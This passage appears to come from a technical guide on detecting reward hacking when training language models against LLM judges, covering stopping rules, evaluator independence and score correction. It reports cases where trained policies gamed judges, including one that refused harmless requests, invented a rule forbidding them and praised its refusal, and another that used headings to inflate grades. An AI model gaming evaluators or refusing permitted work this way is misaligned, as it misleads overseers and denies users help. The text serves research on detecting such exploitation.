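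These results are encouraging, but they do not yet show that the agent can work as an alarm. It read each log after training had ended, when the feature was already common and easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues did not report results for the two runs without exploitation, so the agent's rate of false alarms is unknown. The agent was also less reliable at explaining exploitation than at dating it. In the run that favoured warm closings, it dated the onset correctly but wrongly identified the exploited feature as padding with comments about the answer.

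A person who notices a suspicious feature in recent high-scoring answers can follow the same procedure by counting how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints, finding where it increases, and examining that period closely. Wang and colleagues recommend three pieces of evidence: earlier answers in which the feature is rare, a period in which it spreads, and later answers that still earn high scores for it.

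Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) propose another detector in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. According to Wang and colleagues, it targets training with Direct Preference Optimization and systems other than language models. A developer using GRPO with rubrics would need to retest it in that setting before relying on its alarms.

### A stopping rule and its errors

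A team could combine these measurements into a rule:

1. Before training, choose a reference score, a fixed set of held-out prompts, an interval between evaluations, and the smallest gain that will count as an improvement.
2. Save checkpoints more often than you grade them, so that you can later examine the steps between two evaluations.
3. Pause the run if the reference score falls at two evaluations in a row, or if three evaluations in a row bring no improvement, even if the training judge's score is still rising.
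4. During the pause, have people read high-scoring answers and compare the policy with the starting model without showing them the rubric.
5. If the answers have become worse, return to the best checkpoint and change the judge or the reward. If they have merely stopped improving, keep the best checkpoint. If the alarm was false, resume.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used simulated training runs to test a rule that stops training after two consecutive falls in the evaluation score. In 60% of the runs that trained on a reward model, quality peaked 55% to 75% of the way through training and then declined, while in the rest it rose throughout. The simulator evaluated each run after every 15% of its training and added random noise to the score, which ranged from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the rule was wrong.

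| Standard deviation of the noise | Declining runs that the rule missed | Healthy runs that it stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 11% | 7% |
| 0.08 | 23% | 12% |
| 0.12 | 30% | 14% |

Requiring more falls before stopping makes the rule slower and can prevent it from triggering. With a threshold of four falls, it stopped only 2 jobs, compared with 93 at a threshold of two, because most runs ended before four evaluations had followed the peak. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

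Declines in real runs may be harder to detect than those in the simulation, where quality fell by 0.10 to 0.30 after the peak. Yang and colleagues' science run lost about 0.21, but the weak-judge policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench test lost only 0.015. Mahmoud and colleagues list scores every 50 steps, so both halves of the rule can be tried on real runs. Here a score counts as an improvement if it is at least 0.005 above the last score that counted.

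| Reference score and run | Two falls in a row | Three evaluations without improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench, medical, weak judge | stops at step 300 | stops at step 350 |
| HealthBench, medical, strong judge | never stops | stops at step 450 |
| Panel, medical, weak judge | stops at step 450 | stops at step 400 |
| Panel, science, weak judge | never stops | stops at step 350 |

Waiting for the panel's score to fall twice missed the science run under the weak judge, where the score levelled off while the exploitation rate climbed to 75%. The second condition caught that run. It also stopped the strong-judge run, but only at the last evaluation, after the score had stopped rising. These results illustrate the conditions but don't test them, because the margin of 0.005 was chosen when the scores were already known.

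False alarms become likely when the score is flat. If only independent noise moves the score, any three consecutive evaluations have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and a series of ten has a 77% chance of containing two falls in a row. Stopping does little harm if the policy has finished improving, but it wastes the run if improvement has only slowed. The rule is therefore to pause and review the run before ending it.

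More prompts reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the average change is about 0.008, so a developer who waits for a fall of two standard errors would act only after a drop of about 0.016. That is slightly more than the total decline on HealthBench under the weak judge.

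Grading with the reference judge also costs money. If each training step uses 512 answers and the reference judge costs 20 times as much per answer as the training judge, grading 300 answers every 20 steps adds about 59% to the cost of judging, and grading them every 50 steps adds about 23%. A developer can save money by measuring the self-internalization gap at every evaluation and using the reference judge less often, though the gap would not reveal faults in the rubric.

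Neither half of the rule detects an error that also raises the reference score. Once the team has used a reference score to choose a checkpoint, that score tends to overstate the checkpoint's quality, because the team is more likely to choose a checkpoint that scored well by luck. The team therefore needs other evidence for the final test.

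## Choosing evaluators that do not share the training judge's errors

The final test needs an independent evaluator, a source of evidence about answer quality that meets four conditions:

- It gave no reward during training.
- Nobody used its scores to choose a checkpoint.
- It did not supply the labels from which the training judge learned.
- It makes its mistakes on different answers from the training judge.

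A developer can look up in the run's records whether an evaluator gave rewards, chose checkpoints or supplied labels, but has to measure whether two judges err on different answers. Models from different companies can still make the same errors, because they learn from overlapping text and sometimes from one another's outputs.

A model that never gave a reward can still share the reward model's errors if it labelled the reward model's training data, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the labelling model overrates confident answers. The reward model learns to overrate them too, and the policy learns to sound confident. The labelling model will then score the policy too highly.

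Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in *Preference Leakage*. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had both source models compare the two copies. To calculate the leakage score, they took a judge's win rate for the copy trained on its answers, subtracted the two judges' average win rate for that copy, and divided the difference by that average. If a copy wins 60% of comparisons under its own source model and 40% under the other, the score is 20%.

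The measured score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the source models, and to 2.8% when they were older models from the same families. The score was 5.2% when the source models supplied only preference labels, which the students learned from by Direct Preference Optimization. Of these cases, this is the closest to using an evaluator that labelled the training judge's data. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no effect when paired with each other.

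The judges could not recognise their students' answers much better than chance, but a small classifier was 82% accurate at telling which of three students had written an answer. Asking an evaluator whether an answer looks familiar is therefore not a useful test of independence.

### A policy that deceived its evaluator

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, both to label the judges' training data and to evaluate the finished policies. Its judgments defined quality in the experiment, as the gold model's did in Gao and colleagues' work.

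Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b score answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. They used these to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Some judges gave a score directly, while others, with up to 8 billion parameters, wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for matching its scores. Each judge supplied the rewards for GRPO runs on three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The runs used groups of eight answers, had no KL penalty and lasted up to 1,200 steps. Finally, gpt-oss-120b graded the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

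The policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Most training scores reached the maximum of 9, while the evaluator's scores peaked and then fell. With larger judges, the evaluator's scores peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall, and neither did giving the judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the evaluator's scores rose along with the training scores, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A stopping rule based on the evaluator's score would not have paused these runs.

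Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the answers. The Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 or so answers they inspected. Counting refusals on prompts that the starting model had answered would probably have revealed the change too, with almost no effort.

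The evaluator's original prompt already included safeguards against manipulative answers, because such answers had appeared in preliminary runs. Liu and colleagues changed the prompt's format, content and structure, and added rules aimed at this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The style also misled a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, a language model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The table shows percentage scores for two trained policies and two much more capable models.

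| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a reasoning judge that scores single answers | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

With the pairwise judge, an answer's reward was its win rate against the others in its group, as in Pref-GRPO. Training took about six times as long but produced a policy whose answers misled GPT-4.1 on both parts of the benchmark.

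GPT-4.1 had given no rewards, chosen no checkpoints and labelled no data for these judges. It met every condition except that it shared the training judge's errors, perhaps partly because it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b. The transfer was also incomplete, because the policies that started from Qwen models did not reach similar benchmark scores.

The usual test of the judges did not predict these outcomes. Before policy training, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 examples, using a chance-corrected score on which 100 is perfect agreement.

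| Training judge | Agreement with the evaluator | Evaluator's score for the policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, imitated the evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, imitated the evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | showed the usual exploitation |

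Reasoning alone did not protect a judge from exploitation, since the policies also exploited the judge that had never seen gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. They also exploited a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, though less severely than its non-reasoning counterpart.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the evaluator's reasoning to produce policies that the evaluator rates highly. A less favourable explanation is that imitation made the training judge's weaknesses more like the evaluator's, so the same answers fooled both. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the high-scoring answers were useless to the person asking.

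### How much judges' errors overlap

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families answered questions about what follows from a short text or best explains it, with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. On the main dataset, the nine models together provided as much information as 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31).

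This figure comes from the effective-sample-size formula used earlier for answers within a group, with judges in place of answers. Solving the formula for the average correlation between two judges' errors gives

$$\bar\rho = \frac{n/n_{\text{eff}} - 1}{n-1}$$

If nine judges were worth exactly two votes, their correlation would be $(9/2-1)/8 \approx 0.44$. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset and 0.44 on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. The panel was worth 1.99 votes on RewardBench. At a correlation of 0.39, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

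All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the main dataset. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Rewording the instructions left the effective number of votes at 2.17, and asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94.

Shared difficulty could explain some of this overlap, as it could for answers within a group. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation dropped to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the overlap.

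Using judges from different model families reduced correlation only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data. The correlation there was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and the whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel contributed little compared with adding a model from a new family.

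More capable judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their combined votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. The average error correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07.

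Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. The accuracy of its majority verdicts rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three-model panel reached 93.3%. On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested, at 71.3%. Independence therefore has to be weighed against accuracy, since a judge that guessed at random would make errors unrelated to anyone else's but would be useless.

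Shared errors also affect statistical tests, because ten judges voting on 100 prompts produce 1,000 votes but fewer than 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treats the votes as independent with one that treats each prompt as a single observation. In one category of RewardBench, the first test found a significant difference and the second did not in 28% of samples. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

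### Measuring the overlap on one's own data

Published correlations depend on the task and the models, so a developer should measure the overlap between the training judge and each candidate evaluator directly:

1. Collect about 200 of the policy's answers and label them by a method that neither judge supplied. Kohli's estimates became stable at about this number.
2. Run both judges on every answer, and record a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one.
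3. Compute the correlation between the two lists of errors.
4. Repeat the calculation within hard and easy prompts, and within the main kinds of answer.

If the judges err on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the answers, and both err on a share $p_{12}$, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{p_{12} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

Suppose the training judge is wrong on 40 of 200 answers, the evaluator on 30, and both on 20. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about six answers. The correlation between their errors is $(0.10-0.03)/\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.1275} \approx 0.49$, and the evaluator repeats half of the training judge's mistakes.

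The most useful measure for detecting exploitation is how often the evaluator also accepts wrong answers that the training judge accepted, because training reinforces those answers. The sample should therefore include high-scoring answers from late checkpoints. A sample from the starting policy would have contained few or none of the refusals that gpt-oss-120b misjudged.

A low average correlation can hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the correct labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favoured the other answer. With 20% of labels reversed, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority verdicts became less reliable. The correlations between individual judges, and the answers on which several judges fail, are therefore worth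 examining alongside the average.

### Judges that favour related models

Some of the errors that judges share come from favouring text like their own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. To control for answer quality, they compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

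Every judge favoured itself, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric left the average almost unchanged, at 1.26, and revealing the authors' names reduced it by only 0.09. Hiding the names would therefore not remove the bias. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so the results show that the models disagreed, but not which rankings were right.

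Judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four open model families, with no judge evaluating its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave the same answers an average of 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

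Comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families confuses bias with answer quality. This comparison gives 16 points for the Qwen judge, a figure inflated because Qwen also wrote the best answers. It gives almost zero for Yi, the weakest family, although the Yi judge favoured Yi's answers by 7.6 points more than the other judges did.

Familiarity may explain much of the effect. The judge assigned each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability it assigned a token of another family's answer. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though this does not prove that familiarity caused the effect.

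Precise criteria do not remove a judge's bias towards its own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on whether programs would pass particular unit tests with the actual results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it wrongly passed its own failing programs about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. On HealthBench, favouritism shifted models' scores by up to 10 points relative to a panel's verdicts. Some judges showed no favouritism, and Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own medical answers than on others'.

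A trained policy and its starting model belong to the same family, so an evaluator's fixed bias toward that family should mostly cancel out when a developer compares them. The bias will not cancel out if training changed how closely the policy's writing resembles the evaluator's. A training judge from the evaluator's family could cause this change by rewarding a style that both judges score highly. The safest choice is an evaluator unrelated to the policy, the training judge and the source of the labels.

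A team that has verdicts from several judges can use a regression to test whether judges favour models from their own family. The regression in *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, predicts each verdict from the model that wrote the answer, the model that judged it, and whether the two belong to the same family. The same-family coefficient measures favouritism after allowing for the quality of the answers and the strictness of the judges. In 7,489 verdicts involving Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family.

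### Ranking the evidence

The table orders the main kinds of evidence by how much they usually share with a learned training judge, from most to least.

| Evidence | Shared with the training judge | Cost | Blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same judge, run again | All its systematic errors | One more call per answer | Everything except random noise |
| The same model with a new prompt | The model's knowledge and preferences | One more call and some prompt writing | Weaknesses of the model itself |
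| A model from another family | Many errors, often through similar training data | One call to another model, plus labels to measure the overlap | Mistakes common to many models |
| A panel of several families | Errors that most members share with the judge | Several calls per answer | Unanimous mistakes |
| A reference answer or executable check | Little, unless it also supplied rewards | Preparing answers or tests, then very little | Whatever the answer or test does not cover |
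| Blinded experts | Human biases, if the judge learned from human preferences | Many hours of skilled work | Mistakes they lack the time or knowledge to notice |
| Outcomes in use | Very little | Deployment, waiting and a comparison group | Rare or delayed harm, and effects of other changes |

The order reflects only how independent the evaluators are of the training judge. A set of mathematics problems with known answers is highly independent of a judge that grades counselling replies, but scores on those problems give little evidence of whether the replies improved.

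Rerunning the same judge is useful only for measuring noise. A new prompt can correct errors caused by the instructions, as when the Scale AI panel judged answers without the rubric and found faults that grading with the rubric had missed. A new prompt is much less reliable for correcting errors caused by weaknesses in the model, as when rewording gpt-oss-120b's prompt failed.

Reference answers and executable checks are sometimes wrong too, but usually for different reasons than the training judge. Xin compared rule-based programs with human labels on 5,556 mathematical answers, chosen to include many on which the programs disagreed. A program that required an exact match agreed with the human labels on 76% of answers, and one that ignored differences in spacing and notation agreed on 90%. Both were right on only 60% of answers with units, while a program that compared the numerical values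 was right on all of them. A developer can find such faults by reading a sample of rejected answers in each format. A harder problem is that checking the final answer does not assess tone, relevance or the reasoning that led to it.

Experts can judge those qualities, provided they don't know which policy wrote an answer and see the answers in random order. They still disagree with one another. Awuni and colleagues had three graduate-level researchers compare 400 pairs of answers, then excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. The other two gave the same verdict on 66.5% of the pairs. In Kohli's data, ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That comparison favours people because the human majority defined the correct answer, so an error shared by most annotators counted as correct.

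Human raters may also share the training judge's errors. If the judge learned from people who preferred long, confident answers, similar raters will probably overrate the policy for the same reasons. Experts who have enough time to check facts, and do so, are less prone to this than raters who give a quick preference.

Outcomes in use, such as whether a patient followed sound advice or a program kept working, are the evidence closest to what the training was meant to achieve. Developers need to compare the new policy's outcomes with the old policy's over the same period, because users and their requests also change. User ratings are weaker evidence than outcomes, since a policy that flatters users can earn good ratings without helping them. Waiting for outcomes exposes people to a policy that may be worse than the old one, so developers should run other tests first.

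### Panels when experts are scarce

Experts often cannot read enough answers. Ansari and colleagues consider human review of thousands of answers from several models too slow and expensive, and recommend panels of judges from different model families. A panel can cover every prompt and checkpoint, while experts check a sample.

There is some evidence that panels improve on single judges. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different model families on tasks where a program could check whether instructions were followed. On each judge's own answers, accuracy stayed the same or rose, and self-preference fell but did not disappear. The panel in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members.

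Kohli's results are less favourable. The nine-judge panel was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member on the main dataset, but 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on the other two. Weighting the votes by accuracy or using other established methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Still, a developer without trusted labels can't know which judge is best, and a panel at least reduces the risk of relying on a single bad one.

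Three to five judges are usually enough, since Kohli's first five judges provided 90% of the independence of all nine. The panel should leave out the training judge, the model that labelled its data and, where possible, models related to either. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest trying a capable model of a different type, even if it is somewhat less accurate, then using labelled answers to check whether it improves the majority verdict.

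Experts should review some unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones. If they see only disagreements, they will miss the cases where the whole panel is wrong, which made up 9.1% of unanimous verdicts in Kohli's main test. A random sample also lets the developer estimate the panel's error rate separately for the trained policy and the starting model. Separate estimates matter because the panel can still compare the two correctly if it overrates both equally, but not if it overrates only the trained policy.

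A panel is cheap, but it only partly reduces the need for expert labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, using it and correcting for its bias can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed. If experts alone would have to label 400 answers to reach a given precision, they would still have to label at least 200 with such a judge's help.

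## Testing the trained model and deciding whether it improved

The scores a developer uses to choose a checkpoint can greatly overstate its quality. In one run of Wang's GSM8K experiments, accuracy at one evaluation was 8.5 percentage points above its starting level, although no policy-judge pair gained more than 4 points on average. A developer who had done only that run and kept that checkpoint would have reported a large gain. The final test therefore needs fresh prompts, an independent evaluator and a decision rule set before the results are known.

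### The test, step by step

1. Write down the question, the main measure and the smallest gain worth having. List the qualities that must not get worse, with the largest loss you would tolerate in each, and state which results will lead you to accept, retrain or reject the policy.
2. Set aside prompts that played no part in training, in the audit or in choosing a checkpoint, and an independent evaluator to grade the answers.
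3. Pick one checkpoint, using only the data from monitoring.
4. Have this checkpoint and the starting model answer the same prompts, with the settings that users will get. If you can, add a control, meaning a policy trained in the same way on correct labels.
5. Have people read a random sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote which.
6. Label enough answers from each model to measure the evaluator's error rates on that model, and correct its scores.
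7. Compute the difference between the models prompt by prompt, with a confidence interval, and apply the rule from step 1.

Before training, or at least before anyone has seen a test result, the developer should write down a specific question, such as "Does the trained policy answer at least 3 percentage points more of our users' questions correctly than the starting model?" Wang wrote a specification for each stage of the experiments and stored its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. A rule written in advance can still be wrong. One of Wang's rules gave a verdict that did not hold at a second preset threshold, so Wang reported both results and did not adopt the verdict.

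Like Wang's runs with correct labels, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* uses a control to distinguish a bad judge from bad training settings. Zhou had Qwen3 models grade their own answers to GSM8K problems, then trained them on the accepted and rejected answers with Direct Preference Optimization. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy widened by about 14 points, while accuracy stayed flat. When Zhou used the answer key to choose the preferred answers instead, the gap changed by less than 1 point and accuracy rose by 3 points.

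The evaluation itself is also worth testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so if the test often finds a significant difference, the pipeline has a fault or its error bars are too narrow. The paper cites a finding that typical pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

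### A policy that jumped from 5% to 95%

*When the Judge Gets Played*, a blog post by Su (2026), describes a test that had fresh prompts but no independent evaluator. Su trained four open models with GRPO on each of four data mixtures, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o gave the reward by comparing each answer with a reference answer. GPT-4o also graded the policy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Su had kept out of training. It accepted about 5% of the SimpleQA answers for the first 400 steps or so, but that share rose to about 95% over the next few hundred. No other run showed this rise.

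Training on HotpotQA gave the policy little chance to learn the facts that SimpleQA tests, so the jump was suspicious in itself. Su first searched the policy's answers for the reference answer or its main words. The table shows the results for 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training.

| Model | Accepted by GPT-4o | Contains the reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
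| Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on a mixture of tasks | 4.7% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o accepted 47 of the policy's 150 answers (31.3%), but 40 of those 47 did not contain the reference answer. Judged by whether its answers contained the reference answer, the policy had not improved. The post does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.

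String matching also makes mistakes, because it misses correct answers that are worded differently and credits answers that contain the right words but assert something else. It counted more correct answers than GPT-4o did for the other two models in the table, so it probably overcounted theirs. These errors are unlikely to explain the 40 unmatched answers, because the policy's answers were unusually long, and longer answers are more likely to match by accident. Labelling those 40 by hand would have shown whether they were correct.

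Su then had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times. It accepted 33.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and 95% to 97% of individual answers got the same grade every time. This rules out a lucky grading run but not a consistent bias. A significance test would not have ruled out that bias either, because it would only have confirmed that the difference between 5.3% and 31.3% is far too large to be chance.

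On HotpotQA, 59% of the policy's answers contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. To test whether this style raised the policy's grades, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to the other models' answers without changing their content, then graded them again. Their scores rose by 7.3 to 12.7 points, or by 12.0 to 17.3 points when GPT-5 did the reformatting.

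A developer can easily run this test on any suspected style, but in Su's version the model that reformats an answer may also correct it. A more knowledgeable model would do so more often, which might be why GPT-5 raised the scores more. A developer could check this by searching the reformatted answers for the reference answer, or by adding the headings with a simple program. The results also don't fully fit Su's explanation that the policy had already found the style GPT-4o favors most. Reformatting by GPT-4o lowered the policy's HotpotQA score by 4 points but raised its SimpleQA score by 10. Formatting added at most 17 points to the other models' scores, while the policy scored 26 points above its starting model, so something else about its answers probably helped.

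Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it, because the problem appeared in only one of the original 16 runs. Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so the scores would not reveal an exploit that fools the judge.

### When the verdict depends on the measurement

Even with an answer key, the test result can depend on how the developer generates and reads the answers. A small 2026 experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems. One run rewarded an answer if its last number matched the key, and another only if the matching number was between two tags.

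| Measurement | Starting model | Last number rewarded | Tagged number rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely answer (greedy decoding), read by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 48% |
| Randomly sampled answer, last number checked by a program | 26.5% | 32.5% | 28.2% |

The first run lost 14 points on one measurement and gained 6 on the other. The second run hardly changed on either, but its own reward rose from 10% to 27%. Most of that rise came from the model learning to use the tags, which appeared in 42% of answers at the start and 89% at the end. In a third run, which rewarded only the format, every answer was in the right format by the end, but accuracy fell from 23% to 2.5%.

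Each run used one random seed, and the greedy test had only 50 problems, so the 14-point drop is a net loss of seven problems and could be due to chance. But the two figures can both be correct, since Wang's policies also improved their random samples without clearly improving their greedy answers.

The developer has to choose a measurement that matches how people will use the model. If users will get sampled answers, more reliable sampling benefits them, though it is not evidence that the policy can solve new problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to make scores less noisy, because the test would then measure different behaviour.

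### Correcting a judge's score with labelled answers

If a judge accepts a share $a$ of a policy's answers and a share $\theta$ of them are really right, then

$$a = \mathrm{TPR}\,\theta + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{a - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

The formula comes from medical screening, where doctors use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores from an LLM judge, with the two error rates estimated from human-labelled answers.

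Take a judge that accepts 80% of the starting model's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. If it accepts 47% of all the answers, the formula gives $(0.47-0.25)/0.55 = 40\%$ right. After training, it accepts 88%. With the same error rates, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.88-0.25}{0.80-0.25} = 115\%$$

which is impossible, so the rates must have changed. Now suppose the developer labels 200 of the trained policy's answers and finds that 60 are right and 140 wrong. The judge accepts 57 of the 60 and 119 of the 140, so the new rates are 0.95 and 0.85, and the formula gives

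$$\frac{0.88-0.85}{0.95-0.85} = 30\%$$

The acceptance rate nearly doubled while accuracy fell by a quarter.

Out-of-date acceptance rates can produce an accuracy estimate that is plausible but wrong. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones before training. After two rounds of self-training, it accepted 94% of all answers. Using the old rates to correct that figure would give an estimated accuracy of 92%, but accuracy measured against the answer key was 20%.

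#### Why the corrected estimate is so uncertain

The second estimate is more accurate than the first, but it is also very imprecise. If the developer had measured a false-positive rate of 0.83 instead of 0.85, the formula would have given 42%, and at 0.87 it would have given 13%. Lee and colleagues derive the approximate variance of the estimate:

$$\frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}$$

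Here $n$ is the number of answers the judge graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the labelled set. With 1,000 graded answers and the 200 labels above, the square root of the numerator is about 2.5 percentage points. Dividing by $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR} = 0.10$ gives a standard error of about 25 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 79%.

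The labels alone give a much better estimate. Sixty right answers in a random sample of 200 give an estimated accuracy of 30%, with a standard error of 3.2 points and a 95% interval of about 24% to 36%. When a judge accepts right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, its verdicts add almost no information to the labels.

A method called PPI++ allows for this. It starts from the share of labelled answers that are right and adjusts it by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on all the answers and on the labelled ones. The fraction is larger for better judges. In this example it is about 0.2, and the judge reduces the variance by at most 2%. For the starting model, the same judge could have reduced it by up to 29%.

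#### Measuring the error rates on both models

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the share of right answers changes, provided the judge's error rates don't. If those rates were the same for every model, a developer could measure them once and reuse them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the corrected estimates can be badly wrong when the rates differ between models.

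Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma ($\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$ of 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38).

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Raw acceptance rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
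| Correction with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Correcting with shared rates made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. Separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use, and PPI++ gave the correct direction but too large a lead. Fiedler recommends reporting $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$ for each model, with a confidence interval for the difference. A small difference doesn't guarantee that the shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost level.

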